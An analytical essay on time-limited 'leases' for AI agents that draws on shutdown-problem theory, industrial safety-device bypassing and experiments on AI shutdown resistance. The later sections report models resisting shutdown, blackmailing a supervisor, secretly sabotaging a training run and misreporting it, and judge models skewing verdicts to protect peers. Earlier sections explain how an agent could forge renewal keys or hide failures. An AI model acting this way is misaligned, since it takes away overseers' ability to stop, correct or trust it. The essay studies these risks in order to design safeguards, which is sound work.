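In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Under the lease, an agent that leaves the mechanism alone has a 5% chance of stopping at each renewal. Trying to prevent the stop would lower that chance, and trying to cause it would raise it.

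Under the first theorem, an agent that prefers what happens if it continues will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to stop will reliably try to cause it. One of the theorem's six conditions, "Better Chances", requires an agent that prefers one outcome to another also to prefer a higher chance of getting it. The reasoning is the same as in the inequality, but it includes no downside to interfering and doesn't require a number for *V*.

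Another condition is that the agent has no aversion to interference itself. Engineers could try to remove this condition by training such an aversion, but Thornley doubts that they could be sure it was strong and general enough. They cannot yet explain or predict well how AI systems behave, and it is hard to define what counts as manipulating a button.

The second theorem concerns agents that might have no preference about stopping. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 possible pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of those pairs. For instance, if it is indifferent between a short run and a long run with three facts each, it must prefer a long run with four facts to that short run.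 Since one more fact can end the indifference, a useful agent will usually have some reason to prevent or cause its shutdown.

Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to interfere with its own shutdown. Suppose an agent prefers finding six facts this hour and two the next to finding six and then being shut down. Suppose it is also patient enough to prefer finding five facts this hour and four the next to finding six and then two. It must then prefer finding five and then four to being shut down after finding six, so it will give up a fact now to avoid a shutdown later. A company cannot easily avoid the problem by building an agent without any patience, because such an agent would be of little use for long tasks.

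The theorems show that even a well-designed, ordinary agent can have an incentive to interfere, which makes it more important how much an agent would have to give up to do so. They do not establish how large *V* is for any actual system, or how often an agent would gain overall by interfering.

### What a request changes

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. He compares this agent to his dog, which would rather eat something unpleasant it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told. An AI agent might likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would turn out badly, and the agent may also care about respecting the request.

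Thorstad challenges the claim that it is difficult to build competent agents that would obey a request to stop if their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that anyone defending this claim must also show that the agents would be badly mistaken about human preferences or would care little about them. He is right that Thornley's theorem does not show this.

His argument applies less well to a lease, because an engineer who dislikes the summary can let the lease expire by doing nothing. The agent may receive no request and no reason. It also has time to act before she decides. At 9:20 nobody has refused anything, but the agent can predict a decision at about 9:55 and another every hour after that. It could secure its future renewals at 9:20, before any request could change its preferences.

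A company could partly fix this by having the engineer send an explicit refusal with her reasons, as well as withholding her signature. An agent that respects requests would then know that it had received one, although Carey's faulty system would misinterpret the reasons. If the message got lost, the lease would still lapse without her signature.

### Holtman's permission message

Holtman addresses *V* directly, and one of his designs closely resembles a lease. He simulates an agent that runs a car factory and earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After people press a button to end petrol production, it loses 2 for each petrol car. They will press the button after six time steps if the agent does not influence them, but it can build nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a delay. The uncorrected agent does lobby, and when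 each step of lobbying delays the press by 1.5 steps or more, the people never press the button in the factory's lifetime.

Holtman's remedy compensates the agent. When people press the button, the agent receives the difference between the reward it would have expected without the press and the reward it now expects. Its expected total is then the same whether or not they press it, so *V* is zero, and the simulated agent stops lobbying. The gain from an action, (*q′* − *q*)*V*, is also zero however much the action would raise the chance of renewal, so even a small cost should deter it.

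However, the compensation does not cancel any gain from the interference itself. Holtman tests this by letting the agent press or disable the button when doing so also changes its output of cars. The agent leaves the button alone if output falls by 1%, is indifferent if output stays the same, and presses or disables the button if output rises by 1%. Holtman therefore requires that the agent lose more by interfering than it gains. He thinks designers can usually arrange this by building the button so that tampering with it takes substantial physical resources. Carey is less optimistic about a simpler form of compensation, because an agent might find another use for the resources tied up in its shutdown button and gain slightly by avoiding it.

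Holtman suggests making interference harder by having a remote operations centre periodically send the agent a new message giving it permission to keep using its current reward function. The centre signs each message with a private key unknown to the agent. A process inside the agent checks for the messages and treats their absence as a press of the stop button. People can therefore stop normal operation by telling the centre to stop sending messages.

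The key is the weak point, because an agent that obtained it could build a fake centre that sent valid messages, and the real centre's silence would then have no effect. Holtman notes that the agent could in theory get the key by breaking the encryption, but this would take a lot of resources. Physical, cyber and institutional security can make stealing the key from the centre take a lot of resources too. He also suggests a "safety zone" around the agent's computer and message receiver, with a penalty if any object enters it, though he acknowledges the agent might find loopholes in the zone's definition.

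An ordinary agent with the ten-renewal task would be deterred only if it lost more than 40 by obtaining the key. Holtman's compensated agent would be deterred if it lost more than the key is worth for other purposes, which could still be a lot. If the key also gave access to more computing power, the agent might steal it to do more work and gain control of its lease as a side effect. A company should therefore use the renewal key only to renew the lease.

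Holtman's design also puts the check inside the agent, while the software agent's enforcement point is on a separate machine. He relies on the agent's incentive to protect its reward function, which includes the compensation, and shows that this incentive has limits. When an outsider in the simulation offers the agent extra petrol cars to delete the compensation, it refuses four cars and accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the offer must reach about 5,000 cars before the agent accepts. A separate enforcement point, or a licence check in a computing chip, would still work after the agent had changed its objective.

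Sub-agents are a harder problem. In one simulation, the agent can add a second petrol-car line run by a sub-agent, with or without a stop function, at the same price. The compensated agent is indifferent between the two. When Holtman adds a penalty for losing the means to carry out the shutdown properly, the agent avoids building the version without a stop function.

The penalty does not work if the second line makes only petrol engines. Rewards after the button press are based on complete cars, so none of the agents Holtman tested has an incentive to give the engine-making sub-agent a stop function. He expects advanced agents to keep control of their sub-agents anyway, because their own plans might change, but he does not prove this. Similarly, making the software agent indifferent to its own shutdown would not make its lease cover jobs it had set up elsewhere.

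Indifference also has a practical drawback. The compensated agent plans as though nobody will press the button, even if it can predict the press exactly, and in one simulation it invests in equipment that it never uses. An agent on a lease that planned this way would have no reason to save its work before the lease ran out, which is another argument for giving the cleanup to a separate program.

Holtman's proofs cover agents that maximise a reward function their designers have written down, in worlds where nothing can force a change to that function. Developers train current AI models by trial and error and do not know exactly what objective, if any, the models have learned, so they could not calculate the compensation precisely. Any shortfall would leave *V* above zero.

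### An agent with no preference about length

Thornley favours a different way of removing *V*. His second theorem assumes that an agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them, and he proposes training agents for which this is false. Such an agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers a ten-hour run with more work done to one with less, but it has no preference between any ten-hour run and any three-hour run, even if one of them is made better.

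This would remove the agent's possible gain of 40 on the ten-renewal task. That gain comes entirely from making a full-length run more likely than a shorter one, and the agent would not give up anything for that. Nobody would have to calculate compensation, either.

Two of Holtman's problems remain. The agent would still interfere if doing so helped it get more done in a run of any given length, for instance if the signing key also gave access to extra machines. It might also have a reason to extend its work beyond the reach of the lease. If it values everything that results from its actions, including work done after its own shutdown, it could get more out of a three-hour run by starting a job elsewhere that continued into the fourth hour. Whether it would do so depends on whether its training treats such a job as part of the agent. Holtman has the same difficulty in defining a sub-agent.

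A lease also causes a problem that an off-button does not, because the agent may have to submit a summary or ask for a renewal to keep running. An agent with no preference about how long it runs has no reason to do this unless it also helps with its current work.

Thorstad describes a similar drawback in experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid without favouring longer or shorter runs. He considers a grid where a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button to collect both coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length chooses randomly between the short and long runs, even if the long run offers far more coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness, which compares runs of the same length, does not capture this loss. With an agent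 on a lease, the company could avoid the loss by having a separate program send the engineer the summary and request each renewal.

### An agent whose main goal is to be switched off

Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes making *V* negative. The AI system's primary goal would be its own shutdown, and it would do useful work only as a secondary goal, if it could not get itself shut down. In another version, shutdown is its only goal, and its developers promise to switch it off if it does its assigned work well. An earlier design by Martin and colleagues gave an agent negative rewards until it reached a shutdown state. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working.

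Conitzer tries to keep the system working by making shutdown difficult. He puts the system in an inner sandbox, a restricted computing environment, inside a much stronger outer one, with an off-switch between the two. Any capability that would worry the developers should also enable the system to break out of the inner sandbox and press the switch. For example, the developers could set up a public website that shuts the system down when it visits, so that a system that gained unrestricted web access could immediately switch itself off. A system that was not yet dangerous would fail to escape, so it would do its work instead.

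He also gives an informal proof, based on four assumptions, that this would prevent dangerous systems. For every dangerous level of capability, some lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. The developers must test a system between those levels before building a stronger one. That system must escape and press the switch immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. He worries, among other things, that developers would respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, and that a system might do great damage to make sure it is shut down.

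A lease conflicts with this scheme because it makes shutdown easy. The agent could achieve its main goal by doing nothing until ten o'clock. The promise to switch it off after good work would not motivate it, since bad work would also get it switched off. The agent might even gain by lowering *q*, for example by deleting a customer's records so that the engineer refuses to renew. The company could restart the agent whenever its work had been poor, but then the engineer's refusal would not really stop it.

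The scheme removes the incentive to forge renewals, since an agent that wants to stop has no use for them. It would fit a lease better if the agent could not affect ordinary renewals and had a separate off-switch that only a dangerously capable system could reach. The company would then need the lease mainly in case training had failed to produce the intended goal. Conitzer recognises that risk and points out that a language model's output is shaped by more than the goal a developer puts in its prompt.

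### Earning a renewal and manipulating one

The inequality treats all ways of raising *q* alike. Suppose the agent could increase the chance of renewal from 95% to 99% either by checking its work more carefully, which takes 2 units of effort, or by hiding a failed test, which takes 1. If it cares only about renewal, it will hide the test, even though only careful checking would improve what the engineer is trying to judge.

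The record of renewals may not show whether an agent has improved or is hiding bad work. Suppose 95 of every 100 hours of work are acceptable and the engineer correctly refuses to renew after the other five. If the agent improves until 99 hours are acceptable, she will renew 99 times. If the agent instead hides four of the five bad hours, she will also renew 99 times, but four of those renewals will be mistakes. A rising renewal rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent has become more reliable, unless someone compares a sample of renewals with evidence the agent could not alter. The problem also applies to agents that learn from feedback, which, as Holtman notes, have an incentive to manipulate people into giving feedback that removes obstacles to their goals.

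A useful test is whether the engineer would have allowed the action if the agent had asked her first. She would probably allow a reminder that the lease was about to expire, even though it raises *q*. She would not allow the agent to hide a failed test or deliberately leave a database half-converted when the lease was due for renewal. Deny by default can enforce some of these limits by giving the agent no write access to the test records and no part in preparing the summary. It is harder to restrict how persuasive the agent is or what state it leaves the company's systems in, because it needs to communicate and change those systems to do its job.

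## How operators and attackers have defeated industrial safety devices

Long before anyone proposed leases for AI agents, people worked beside machines that stopped unless certain conditions held. Some of these people had good reason to keep the machines running, and accident investigators and insurers have recorded how some of them defeated the safety devices. One of the most useful cases, though, involves a man who had no motive to defeat one.

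### A dead-man pedal that worked as designed

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla left Waterfall station in New South Wales, accelerated under full power and overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found a high probability that an existing medical condition had incapacitated the driver shortly after he left the station. The train's dead-man mechanism, which was meant for this emergency, did not trip.

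A driver could keep the train running either by twisting and holding a handle or by resting one or both feet on a pedal, which had to stay in a middle position. Too little pressure on the pedal, or too much, as might come from a driver slumping forward, would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. The pedal took much less force to hold than to set. On this train and five others of its type, investigators needed 84 to 96 newtons to set it, and it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, roughly the weight of four to five and a half kilograms. No specification gave a minimum for this release force.

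The investigators had three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight act as unconscious drivers in a simulator. With both feet forward on the pedal, a person of more than 110 kg could hold the pedal in position with the weight of the legs alone, and the driver weighed about 118 kg. Tests in the spare cab of a moving train confirmed that the simulator results were realistic. An unconscious person could also keep the handle twisted, but the investigators could not reproduce that reliably.

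No part of the mechanism had broken, and it passed its functional tests after the accident. At routine inspections every 90 days, an engineer pressed the pedal until an indicator lit up. This test would detect a failed switch, but it could not show that a limp leg would also light the indicator. A failure rate for the switch would not have revealed the problem either, because the switch was working.

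People at the State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known about the weakness for years. In November 1988, one of its instructors wrote that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer replied that it could not reproduce the effect, then conceded in 1991 that a driver heavier than 115 kg could theoretically do it. Staff later documented the mechanism's deficiencies in many letters and papers, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had improved its safety function. Trust in a dead-man mechanism can also weaken the defences around it. The authority based other precautions, including its medical procedures for drivers, on the assumption that the mechanism was infallible.

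The authority also relied on the train's guard, who had his own emergency brake but did not use it. Guards' training did not cover how to recognise and stop a speeding train, and some junior guards seemed reluctant to challenge a driver about anything.

### Wedged pedals and habitual responses

The investigators also heard that some drivers defeated the pedal on purpose, by wedging it with a signal flag from the cab. The area under the driver's desk in the crashed train's rear car had wear marks that fitted a flag handle. The investigators found similar marks in all 29 cars they sampled at random from other trains. The marks suggest the practice was widespread, but they do not show how many drivers did it, because maintenance staff may have made some of them.

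The drivers' motives are less clear. The authority's files included complaints that the dead-man system was hard to use and caused injuries such as repetitive strain. Holding a control in position for hours is tiring, and most drivers will never have the emergency the system guards against.

A wedge or an unconscious driver's leg can supply steady pressure but cannot respond to a vigilance device's buzzer. The Waterfall train had no vigilance device, although several other types of train in the state did. An expert report for the official inquiry concluded that such a device would have prevented the accident by braking the train to below the speed at which it overturned.

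The run that investigators timed ended about 68 seconds after the driver's last probable action. Only vigilance devices that account for the train's speed and the driver's other actions could complete their cycle of waiting, warning and braking in under a minute. The NSW Ministry of Transport warned that a train could reach overturning speed within even the shortest cycle, so a vigilance device could not fully replace a dead-man pedal. A one-hour lease has the same limitation if an agent can do serious harm in ten minutes.

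A train's vigilance device also uses a proxy, treating a button press as a sign that the driver is alert. Pressing the button at every buzz is simple enough to become a reflex, so a drowsy driver might do it without looking at the track. Counting the driver's use of the throttle and brake as responses helps a little, because those actions are part of driving. People who routinely approve an AI agent's requests may develop a similar habit.

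### How common bypassing is

Factory machines often have an interlock, a switch that stops dangerous movement when someone opens a door or guard. This is a simple form of deny by default, since the machine may move only while the guard is shut. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) examines how often workers in German metalworking plants disable interlocks and similar devices.

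The figure that writers on machine safety often cite from this study, that people had bypassed about 37% of protective devices, is an average of opinions. The questionnaire asked people what percentage of devices were bypassed "in your opinion", and 940 people answered. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) and *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) both present the figure as something the study showed. The accident insurers' umbrella organisation, DGUV, now publishes the full German report, which includes the figure, together with the questionnaire.

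About 65% of the respondents were insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were shop-floor workers or managers attending training courses. The company specialists gave a lower average, just under a third. Nobody counted the devices. The researchers considered a full count but judged it impractical because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies. The 37% is therefore not a measured rate, but it is good evidence that informed people thought bypassing was very common.

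The insurers' inspectors also studied 202 bypassed machines on site. They completed a detailed form whenever they found a bypassed device or a worker pointed one out, so this sample cannot show how common bypassing is either, but it is more useful for explaining why people do it. When the inspectors asked what the operators gained, about a quarter of the answers were faster work or higher output. Other answers included a better view of the work and a quicker way to clear faults. In about 9% of cases, the job required the bypass.

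Poor design explains some of the bypassing. On some 30 to 40% of the machines whose safety devices workers had bypassed for automatic running or setting up, there was no safe way to do the job with the device in place. Most of these machines were not old, since 58% dated from 1995 or later. Bypassing a device took twelve minutes on average, so if it saved a worker five minutes a shift, the worker would make up that time by the third shift.

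More than two-thirds of the bypasses that workers made for a special task stayed in place when the machine returned to automatic running. Managers tolerated the practice in nearly 60% of cases, and in 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the company how to do it. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the danger at 4.23 on average and operators at 2.53. The researchers' explanation is that people who have worked unsafely many times without harm come to believe that nothing will ever happen.

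The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents. Bypassing was not the sole cause of every incident, and there was no comparison group of machines with working devices, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how much bypassing raised the risk.

A later survey, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, produced a lower average.

| | Survey in 2004 | Survey in 2020–22 |
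|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| What they estimated | Share of protective devices bypassed | Share of machines with bypassed devices |
| Average estimate | Just under 37% | 27.2% |

The two averages are not directly comparable, because the second survey asked about machines rather than devices and covered other industries. Still, about 57% of respondents thought bypassing had declined over the previous decade, while 18.5% thought it had increased. Respondents named fault-finding as the task that most often led to bypassing. About 45% said workers often or constantly bypassed movable guards, while 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which tend to interrupt work less.

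About half of the respondents knew of a case where a supervisor was aware of a bypass. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Otto, 2022) reports a statistically significant link between managers' tolerance of bypassing and both its frequency and the resulting accidents. The causation could run either way, since managers may stop objecting to something everyone does. Even so, an organisation that puts an AI agent on a lease should not assume that only the agent will want to bypass it.

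### Assessing the incentive to defeat an interlock

The international standard for interlocks, ISO 14119, treats the wish to defeat a device as a design problem. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a chapter on minimising the motivation to defeat an interlock, which also covers ways to make defeating it harder.

DGUV's research institute developed the assessment method that the standard adopted, and DGUV's web application *MaSeM* is based on it. The assessor first lists the machine's operating modes and protective devices. For each device, the assessor then lists every task that people carry out in the area it protects and rates what they would gain on that task if the device were out of action, such as higher output or a better view. The application uses these ratings to determine the incentive to defeat the device. If a device makes a task harder or impossible,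 there is an incentive to defeat it.

DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, divides the remedies for bypassing safety devices into prevention, obstruction and identification. Prevention means removing the reason to bypass, for instance by adding a slow mode in which a trained worker can safely watch the tool with the guard open. Obstruction means making a bypass take more time or material. Identification means having the control system check that the safety device behaves as it should at each stage of the work. The guide warns that if a bypass is easy, people may use it even when they have little to gain.

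These remedies correspond to the terms of the inequality (*q′* − *q*)*V* > *c*. Prevention reduces the gain on the left, and obstruction raises *c*. Identification does some of both, because a bypass that someone soon discovers gains less and may lead to a penalty. An assessor following the standard can work out what a bypass would make easier by going through the tasks, and does not need to know what a particular worker wants.

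A company could do the same for its software agent by listing each job the agent has to do, noting where the lease or the permission rules would interrupt it, and asking who would gain from bypassing them. Suppose the agent has to restart a customer's service at three in the morning, when no engineer is on duty to renew the agent's lease. The customer, the company and any agent that aims to complete the job would all gain if the lease were renewed without anyone considering it. The company could remove that incentive by having someone on duty or by letting a simple, separate program restart the service.

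The evidence that this approach reduces bypassing is limited. In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, five safety practitioners in Quebec applied a related tool to 18 machines and 37 activities. They gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82%, which shows they found it useful but does not show whether workers bypassed fewer guards afterwards.

### How needless trips lead to bypassing

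The same paper reviews why people bypass protective devices. Reasons include unreliable devices and machines that stop too often. Fail-safe designs are especially prone to needless stops.

Needless trips can far outnumber useful ones, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If the software agent runs all year on a one-hour lease, it needs 8,760 renewals. Suppose 2% of them fail by accident and the engineer has good reason to refuse one. The agent would then stop about 176 times, and 175 of those stops would be needless. At twenty minutes each, the needless stops would take up about 58 hours. Staff who had restarted the agent a hundred times without finding anything wrong would probably expect the next stop to be needless too. They might extend the lease to a week or have a program renew it automatically, and either change would weaken the protection without any action by the agent.

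The same pressure affected an alarm on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. After an explosion on the rig killed eleven people in 2010, its chief electronics technician told US investigators that the crew had set the general alarm not to sound automatically. He said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. The alarm then had the same weakness as an off-button, since it depended on somebody to activate it by hand.

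Making a device harder to bypass does not address this pressure, and may annoy people more. Fewer needless trips would help. For example, a second communication line to the enforcement point would give staff fewer reasons to weaken the lease, though it would not make renewals harder to spoof.

### Stuxnet and Triton

Workers usually bypass guards to get on with their job, but Stuxnet was a deliberate attack. Security researchers discovered the malware in 2010, after it had infected the industrial controllers that ran centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators false readings of normal operation.

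An operator with a stop button had no reason to press it, because the screen showed nothing wrong. A lease would not have helped if the person renewing it had relied on the same screen. The best protection against this kind of attack is to give that person evidence through a separate channel. For the software agent, that evidence could be the network gateway's traffic log or the cloud provider's bill, as long as the agent cannot alter it.

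In the 2017 Triton attack on a petrochemical plant, the attackers targeted the safety controllers. FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that some of the controllers went into their safe state and shut the process down after a check between redundant processors failed. The shutdown led the plant's owner to begin an investigation, which uncovered the malware. FireEye thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage.

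The fail-safe default put the plant into a safe state when its protection was no longer trustworthy, and it exposed an attack that might otherwise have stayed hidden. An agent tampering with its own enforcement point would face a similar risk, since one mistake could trigger the stop it was trying to avoid. However, the controllers could not recognise an attack. They tripped because the attackers made a mistake, which more practice on identical equipment might have prevented.

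A trip also exposes an attack only if somebody investigates it properly. Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to Triton, later described a similar shutdown about two months earlier that had not led anyone to the malware. Staff who are used to needless trips are likely to restart the equipment without investigating. Rules about restarting therefore matter as much as rules about stopping, and they are scarce for AI. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully set out what evidence people must preserve after a stop or when the system may run again.

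### Limits of the comparison

All these cases came to light because something went wrong or somebody looked for a problem. Successes are largely missing, because a dead-man pedal that stops a train after its driver faints rarely leads to a long public inquiry. Bypasses and attacks that nobody discovered are missing too. This selection could make safety devices look weaker or stronger than they are.

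The surveys do not show how often safety devices withstand attempts to defeat them. Even if the 37% estimate were exact, many of the other 63% of devices may never have got in anyone's way, so people may have had no reason to defeat them. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many people tried to defeat a device, and nobody has recorded that.

Factory workers also have physical access to the guard, often with tools nearby, and about three-quarters of the bypasses on the 202 machines did not take much effort. A software agent on rented computers cannot touch a relay in another building. But the Stuxnet and Triton attackers interfered with physical equipment through software, and an agent that maintains a company's systems may already have much of the software access it would need.

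The motives differ as well. A machine operator gets tired, wants to finish the shift and may worry about injury or dismissal. An AI agent cannot be physically injured, and threats of discipline may have no effect on it. The closest match to an agent's situation is probably the 9% of cases in which workers bypassed a device because they could not do the job otherwise. A company puts an agent in much the same position when it assigns a task the agent's permissions do not allow it to complete.

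## Experiments on whether AI models resist being stopped

Since 2025, researchers have given AI models a task and then announced a shutdown that would keep them from finishing it. The best-known experiment is by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety group. They first reported it in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026.

### A shutdown partway through the task

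In one experiment, thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, fetching each one by running a command on an isolated computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would start a script that shut the computer down. A model that accepted the shutdown would run the command and leave the remaining problems unsolved. A run counted as shutdown resistance if the model went on to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

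Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and nothing suggested that the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. The results with added instructions are more informative. When the user's message told the model to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the instruction added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but it fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown should take priority over every other instruction.

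Models also resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, according to BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety training projects. Developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt, which the model receives before any message from a user. OpenAI trains its models to give these rules priority over a user's requests, and the Palisade researchers could not explain why resistance increased. A company that relies on a written rule may therefore get less obedience by putting it in the system prompt.

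### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure which instruction took priority. For their paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it accepted the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
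| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% is not comparable with Palisade's figures, which count only runs in which the model got past the shutdown. The DeepMind team counted a run as a failure if the model did anything other than run the command at once, including just looking around or trying to submit its answers early.

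When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its main task or at least keep its progress. Giving it clear priorities removed the problem, and so did moving the shutdown to the end of the task. Because the team had adjusted the wording in response to Gemini's behavior, they also tested it on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Neither tried to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs.

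A participant in one of BlueDot's projects then spent a week repeating the work with o4-mini and Palisade's code. Under Palisade's instructions, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. Under instructions modelled on DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs. Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with about 0.3%. A company that stopped a thousand agents a day could therefore see up to about three resist each day, even if they behaved like the models in DeepMind's test.

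Palisade had also tried to clarify its instructions, but some resistance remained. When the DeepMind team tested Palisade's clarified wording in their version of the experiment, it worked less well than the team's own wording. Both sets of instructions look clear to a human reader, so a company cannot tell how well an instruction will work just by reading it.

A critic commenting on DeepMind's post argued that unclear instructions were the wrong explanation for the models' behaviour. According to the critic, the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them finish their task, and allowed it only because explicit instructions took priority. The critic also expected this reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. A DeepMind researcher replied that treating shutdown as an obstacle to one particular task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation,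 and that the first was enough to explain the results.

Both sides accept that a model may interfere with a shutdown to finish its work, and the decision theory required no other incentive. They disagree about how far instructions can fix this. Better wording helps if the models are confused. But if they are weighing the benefit of continuing against the instruction, the instruction has to outweigh that benefit in every new situation, including ones its author did not foresee. The DeepMind team did not claim that their instructions would work in other settings.

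More direct tests of self-preservation gave mixed results. In an early round of experiments, the Palisade researchers warned models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, and every model tested resisted more often. DeepMind's warning about replacement had no effect, but it came with an instruction that gave shutdown priority. The models may also have treated these warnings as fiction. Among the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of those without advance notice and 89% of the smaller number with it. Some apparent resistance may therefore be an attempt to solve a puzzle.

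Thorstad adds that the evidence comes from a single maths task, that the task involved no significant harm, and that mainly Grok 4 kept resisting under clear instructions. These are good reasons not to infer that a future system would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. They are less reassuring for a company that uses software agents, since those agents will often have unfinished work and imperfect instructions when a lease runs out.

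### Blackmail and concealed changes

Unlike the maths test, where models could interfere with a script, Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment let them put pressure on a person. In one scenario, as Thorstad describes it, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Under a lease, this would be an attempt to coerce the renewer.

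Anthropic tested sixteen models from several companies in scenarios of this kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, considers the study weak evidence of self-preservation. A harmful act was the model's only way to preserve its goal, so the scenario may have prompted the model to find that solution. Some models also reasoned about what would be good for the company rather than for themselves. Anthropic's researchers, however, thought the artificial setting might lead them to underestimate how often models would behave this way in practice.

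The 2025 results are a poor guide to newer models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They tested newer models for other failures. One of their experiments, which does not involve a shutdown, shows what an agent may do after its supervisors make a decision it objects to.

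In that experiment, an agent works for a fictional AI laboratory and has objected to a planned training run. The project lead has overruled the agent and restricted its permission to post messages. The researchers tested each of twelve models on the scenario twenty times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run without authorisation in 19 of its 20 trials, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid a change once. The other ten models never hid a change, but each interfered openly in 2 to 13 of its trials.

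In one run, Gemini secretly altered the job so it would have no effect, then posted a summary saying the job had completed successfully. It admitted the change only after the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary left anything out. An engineer who relied on that summary to renew a lease would have made a mistake that a few specific questions could have prevented.

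Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these figures as estimates of how often such failures occur in ordinary use. They searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted this one mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and an earlier Claude model. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test. It hid changes in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

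### AI models in the renewer's place

A company that wants short leases might have one AI model review another's work and decide whether to renew. Renewals would then no longer be limited by how many summaries a person can read, but the reviewing model might not be impartial. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found models using deception, data theft and sabotage to prevent the shutdown of other models. The researchers called this peer preservation, and Fortune notes that it could matter to companies that have one AI agent supervise another.

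The Berkeley and Santa Cruz scenarios put models under unusual pressure, so they do not show how often a reviewer would protect an agent in routine work. Lynch and colleagues provide more controlled evidence that a model's judgement can depend on what will happen to the model it is judging. They gave AI judges transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. The correct answer was always no. They varied a sentence about how a developer would use the answer.

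In the first version of that sentence, a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, and Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of 90 trials. In the second version, a "yes" would have that effect, and the error rate fell to 16.7%. Stricter definitions reduced the error rate under the first version to 6.7%, but the model gave no usable answer in about three-quarters of the trials, mostly because it declined to answer. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1% of trials with the first version and the original definitions. However, the researchers chose subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the experiment does not show that other companies' models are better judges.

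Under a lease, an AI reviewer has a comparable reason to adjust its answer, because a "no" stops the agent. One remedy is to ask the reviewer factual questions without mentioning the lease, and have a separate rule turn its answers into a decision. A capable reviewer might still guess how its answers would be used.

### Machines and budgets about to run out

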